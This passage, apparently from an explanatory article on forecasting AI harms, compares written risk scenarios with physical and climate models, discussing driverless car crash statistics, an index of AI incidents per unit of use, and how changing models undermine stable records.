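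Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their process. Scenario writers tend to imagine events like those they already know. The mathematics treats catastrophes as independent, but one newly discovered vulnerability could lead to a series of attacks. Published scenarios could also give criminals ideas. The researchers have not shown that the process improves estimates of AI risk, and they say the best way to find out is to try it.

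A physical simulator can produce events that its programmers never thought of. For example, a climate model can produce an unforeseen heatwave because the heatwave follows from the physics. Written scenarios, however, contain only what the writers, or the AI systems helping them, manage to invent.

### Driverless cars and a changing climate

The contrast between AI and natural hazards is weaker for systems that move through the physical world. Driverless cars face rain, glare and ice, and the laws of motion apply to them at any speed. For example, the formula used to estimate how hard Uber's test car would have had to brake in Tempe is valid for every car. Companies also record how many miles their driverless cars drive, which is a good measure of exposure.

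Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has compared its injury crashes per mile with those of human drivers and found considerably fewer. Injury crashes are common enough for such a comparison. Deaths are harder to compare because the US average is about one road death for every 83 million miles. A fleet would have to drive several hundred million miles before its death rate could be usefully compared with that average.

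Chatbots have no measure of exposure as good as miles driven. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company built a rough equivalent by combining figures on messages, business spending and the amount of text models process. From 2023 to 2025, its index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year and its index of use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so recorded incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. The company considers the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

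Even millions of miles of driving provide little evidence about a situation that rarely occurs in them. For example, people set up construction closures on freeways and can change the layout overnight. If the software misreads a closure, every car in the fleet that meets it may make the same mistake. Physical conditions and exact mileage therefore remove only some of the gaps.

Climate scientists don't have a stable record either. Portland's temperatures since 1938 come from a warming climate, so a summer in the 1940s doesn't represent summers now. A river's record can change even faster when someone builds a dam.

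Climate scientists can adjust for known warming. In their study of the 2021 heatwave, Philip and colleagues let their curve for extreme temperatures shift with the average global temperature, which scientists have measured for well over a century. People forecasting AI harms have no comparable measure to adjust by when a developer replaces one model with another. The version number shows only that the model has changed, not how far or in which direction.
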